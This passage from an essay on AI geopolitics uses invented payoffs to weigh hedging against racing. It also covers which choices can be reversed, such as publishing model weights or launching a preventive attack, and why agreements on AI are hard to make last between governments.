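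Under the invented payoffs, the government could hedge at first, learn which world it is in, and then switch to the best strategy. If switching is free and never too late, the ability to switch is worth up to 19 points, depending on the chance of the fast and closed world. But if a government that starts racing late can't catch up, it would keep hedging in the fast and closed world, and the ability to switch would be worth at most about 10 points. If keeping its options open costs more than that, for instance because it has to pay for factories it may never use, the government should commit to one strategy from the start.

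Waiting can still be right even when it means giving up the chance to race. If flexibility carries no penalty, racing at once beats waiting only when the chance of the fast and closed world is above about 62%. The threshold was 52% without the prospect of learning more. So a government that might lose an option by waiting needs to be fairly confident, though not certain, before it acts.

When a forecast may be wrong, a government's choice of strategy depends heavily on which mistakes it can undo. A government that keeps a model secret can publish it next year, though it will have lost some influence and some customers. Once it publishes the model's weights, it can't take them back. The same reasoning counts heavily against a preventive attack, which a follower can postpone but never reverse. But delay can also cause irreversible losses. If a rival uses the extra year to gain a decisive strategic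 advantage, or to claim most of the energy in the inner solar system, the government that waited may never get another choice.

Flexibility is also less useful against an opponent who can see it. A rival that knows a government's triggers can try to stay just below them, or hide the evidence that would set them off. A government could keep its triggers secret, but then they can't deter anyone. Agreements on AI have a similar problem. Each side would like to be able to leave if the forecast changes, but if leaving is easy, the other side has good reason to keep a secret project going. Two governments that want an agreement to last may have to make leaving difficult, for example by putting their chips in data centres that both control, and accept that they will be stuck with the agreement if their forecasts are wrong.
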